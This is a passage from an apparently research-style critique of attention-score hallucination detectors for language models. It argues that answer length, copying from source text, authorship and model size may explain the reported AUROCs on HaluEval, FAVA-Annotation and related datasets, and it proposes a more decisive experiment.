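**Differences in length between correct and hallucinated answers** can by themselves make a detector look accurate. In the original HaluEval data, correct answers are mostly short names and hallucinated ones are long sentences, so counting words gives an AUROC of 0.97. Volodichev and colleagues removed this difference before testing by keeping equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers at every word count. The attention score's AUROC of 0.88 therefore can't come from the number of words, although the number of tokens could still differ somewhat between the two groups.

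This is the best evidence that the attention score can detect more than length, but it doesn't show that the score detects falsehood, because copying may again explain the result. Many correct HaluEval answers are names that appear in the source text, while less of an invented answer can be copied from it. Copying would help less on DROP and FinanceBench, where the correct answer often has to be calculated, and the score did much worse on both.

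The HaluEval result can't be applied directly to FAVA-Annotation, because the effect of length depends on the dataset. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, hallucinated answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and word count alone has an AUROC of 0.70. Since longer texts tend to have lower attention scores, length would work against the usual rule there. Reporting the AUROC of length alone for the 334 FAVA responses would show how much length contributed to the original result.

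Whether the scoring model **wrote the text** itself seems unimportant on FAVA-Annotation, where Vicuna, which wrote none of the responses, did almost as well as Llama-2-7B. But the responses come from several models, and if one of them makes more errors, a score that varies with that model's style will appear to detect errors. Suppose one model wrote 60% of the hallucinated responses and 40% of the correct ones. Identifying its responses perfectly would give an AUROC of 0.60, so this effect could explain part of the 0.72 AUROC but probably not all of it.

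It may matter more whether a false answer is a natural mistake. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers on request, while the correct ones come from an existing question set. When Binkowski and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer HaluEval's questions, the attention score reached only 0.54 to 0.59, or 0.58 to 0.64 with the best layer. Their prompt, scoring model and treatment of prompt tokens also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers.

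**The scoring model** also differs between tests, and the evidence isn't enough to fully separate its effect from those of the other differences. *LLM-Check* used models from 2023 and early 2024, and most later tests used newer ones. But the dataset clearly matters too, because Vazhentsev and colleagues got opposite results on news summaries and medical questions with the same model.

The scoring models behind all these AUROCs have 3 to 14 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025. Jalilifard and colleagues studied models up to Qwen3-32B, but they compared average self-attention weights and did not test the attention score as a detector. Results from models of this size may not carry over to the much larger systems of late 2026, whose errors may also be harder to detect with a small proxy.

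A more decisive experiment would have one model answer the same questions twice, once in a few words and once in a paragraph. The researchers would fix the layer and the score's direction beforehand, have people label both sets of answers, and report the AUROC for length alone as well as for each score. If the scores worked only on the paragraphs, answer length would be the likely reason. If they failed on both, there would be reason to suspect the FAVA sample.
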